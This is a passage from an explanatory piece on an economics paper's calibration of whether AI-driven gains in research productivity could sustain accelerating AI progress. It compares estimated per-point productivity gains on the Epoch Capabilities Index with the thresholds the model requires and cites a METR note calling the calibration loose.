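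The economists assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year, so the first factor is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate the last factor at 6.5. The condition then requires $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

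The economists estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, and spreading it over 16 points gives $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would mean about 4% per point.

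The 15% threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The economists list several estimates, and putting them into the same formula gives quite different results:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining at frontier scale) | 18% |
| 3 times (the value used) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (the whole training process) | 13% |
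| 10 times (a higher estimate for the whole process) | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough, but a gain of 4% is too small in every row. The threshold is higher if research effort is growing faster than the economists assume. They note that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months, but they leave this growth out because they don't know how much of total research spending that compute represents.

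The gain per point has probably been rising, since recent models help researchers much more than early ones did. In a note on the paper, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR (2026) call the calibration "very loose". They say that the evidence for any single bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
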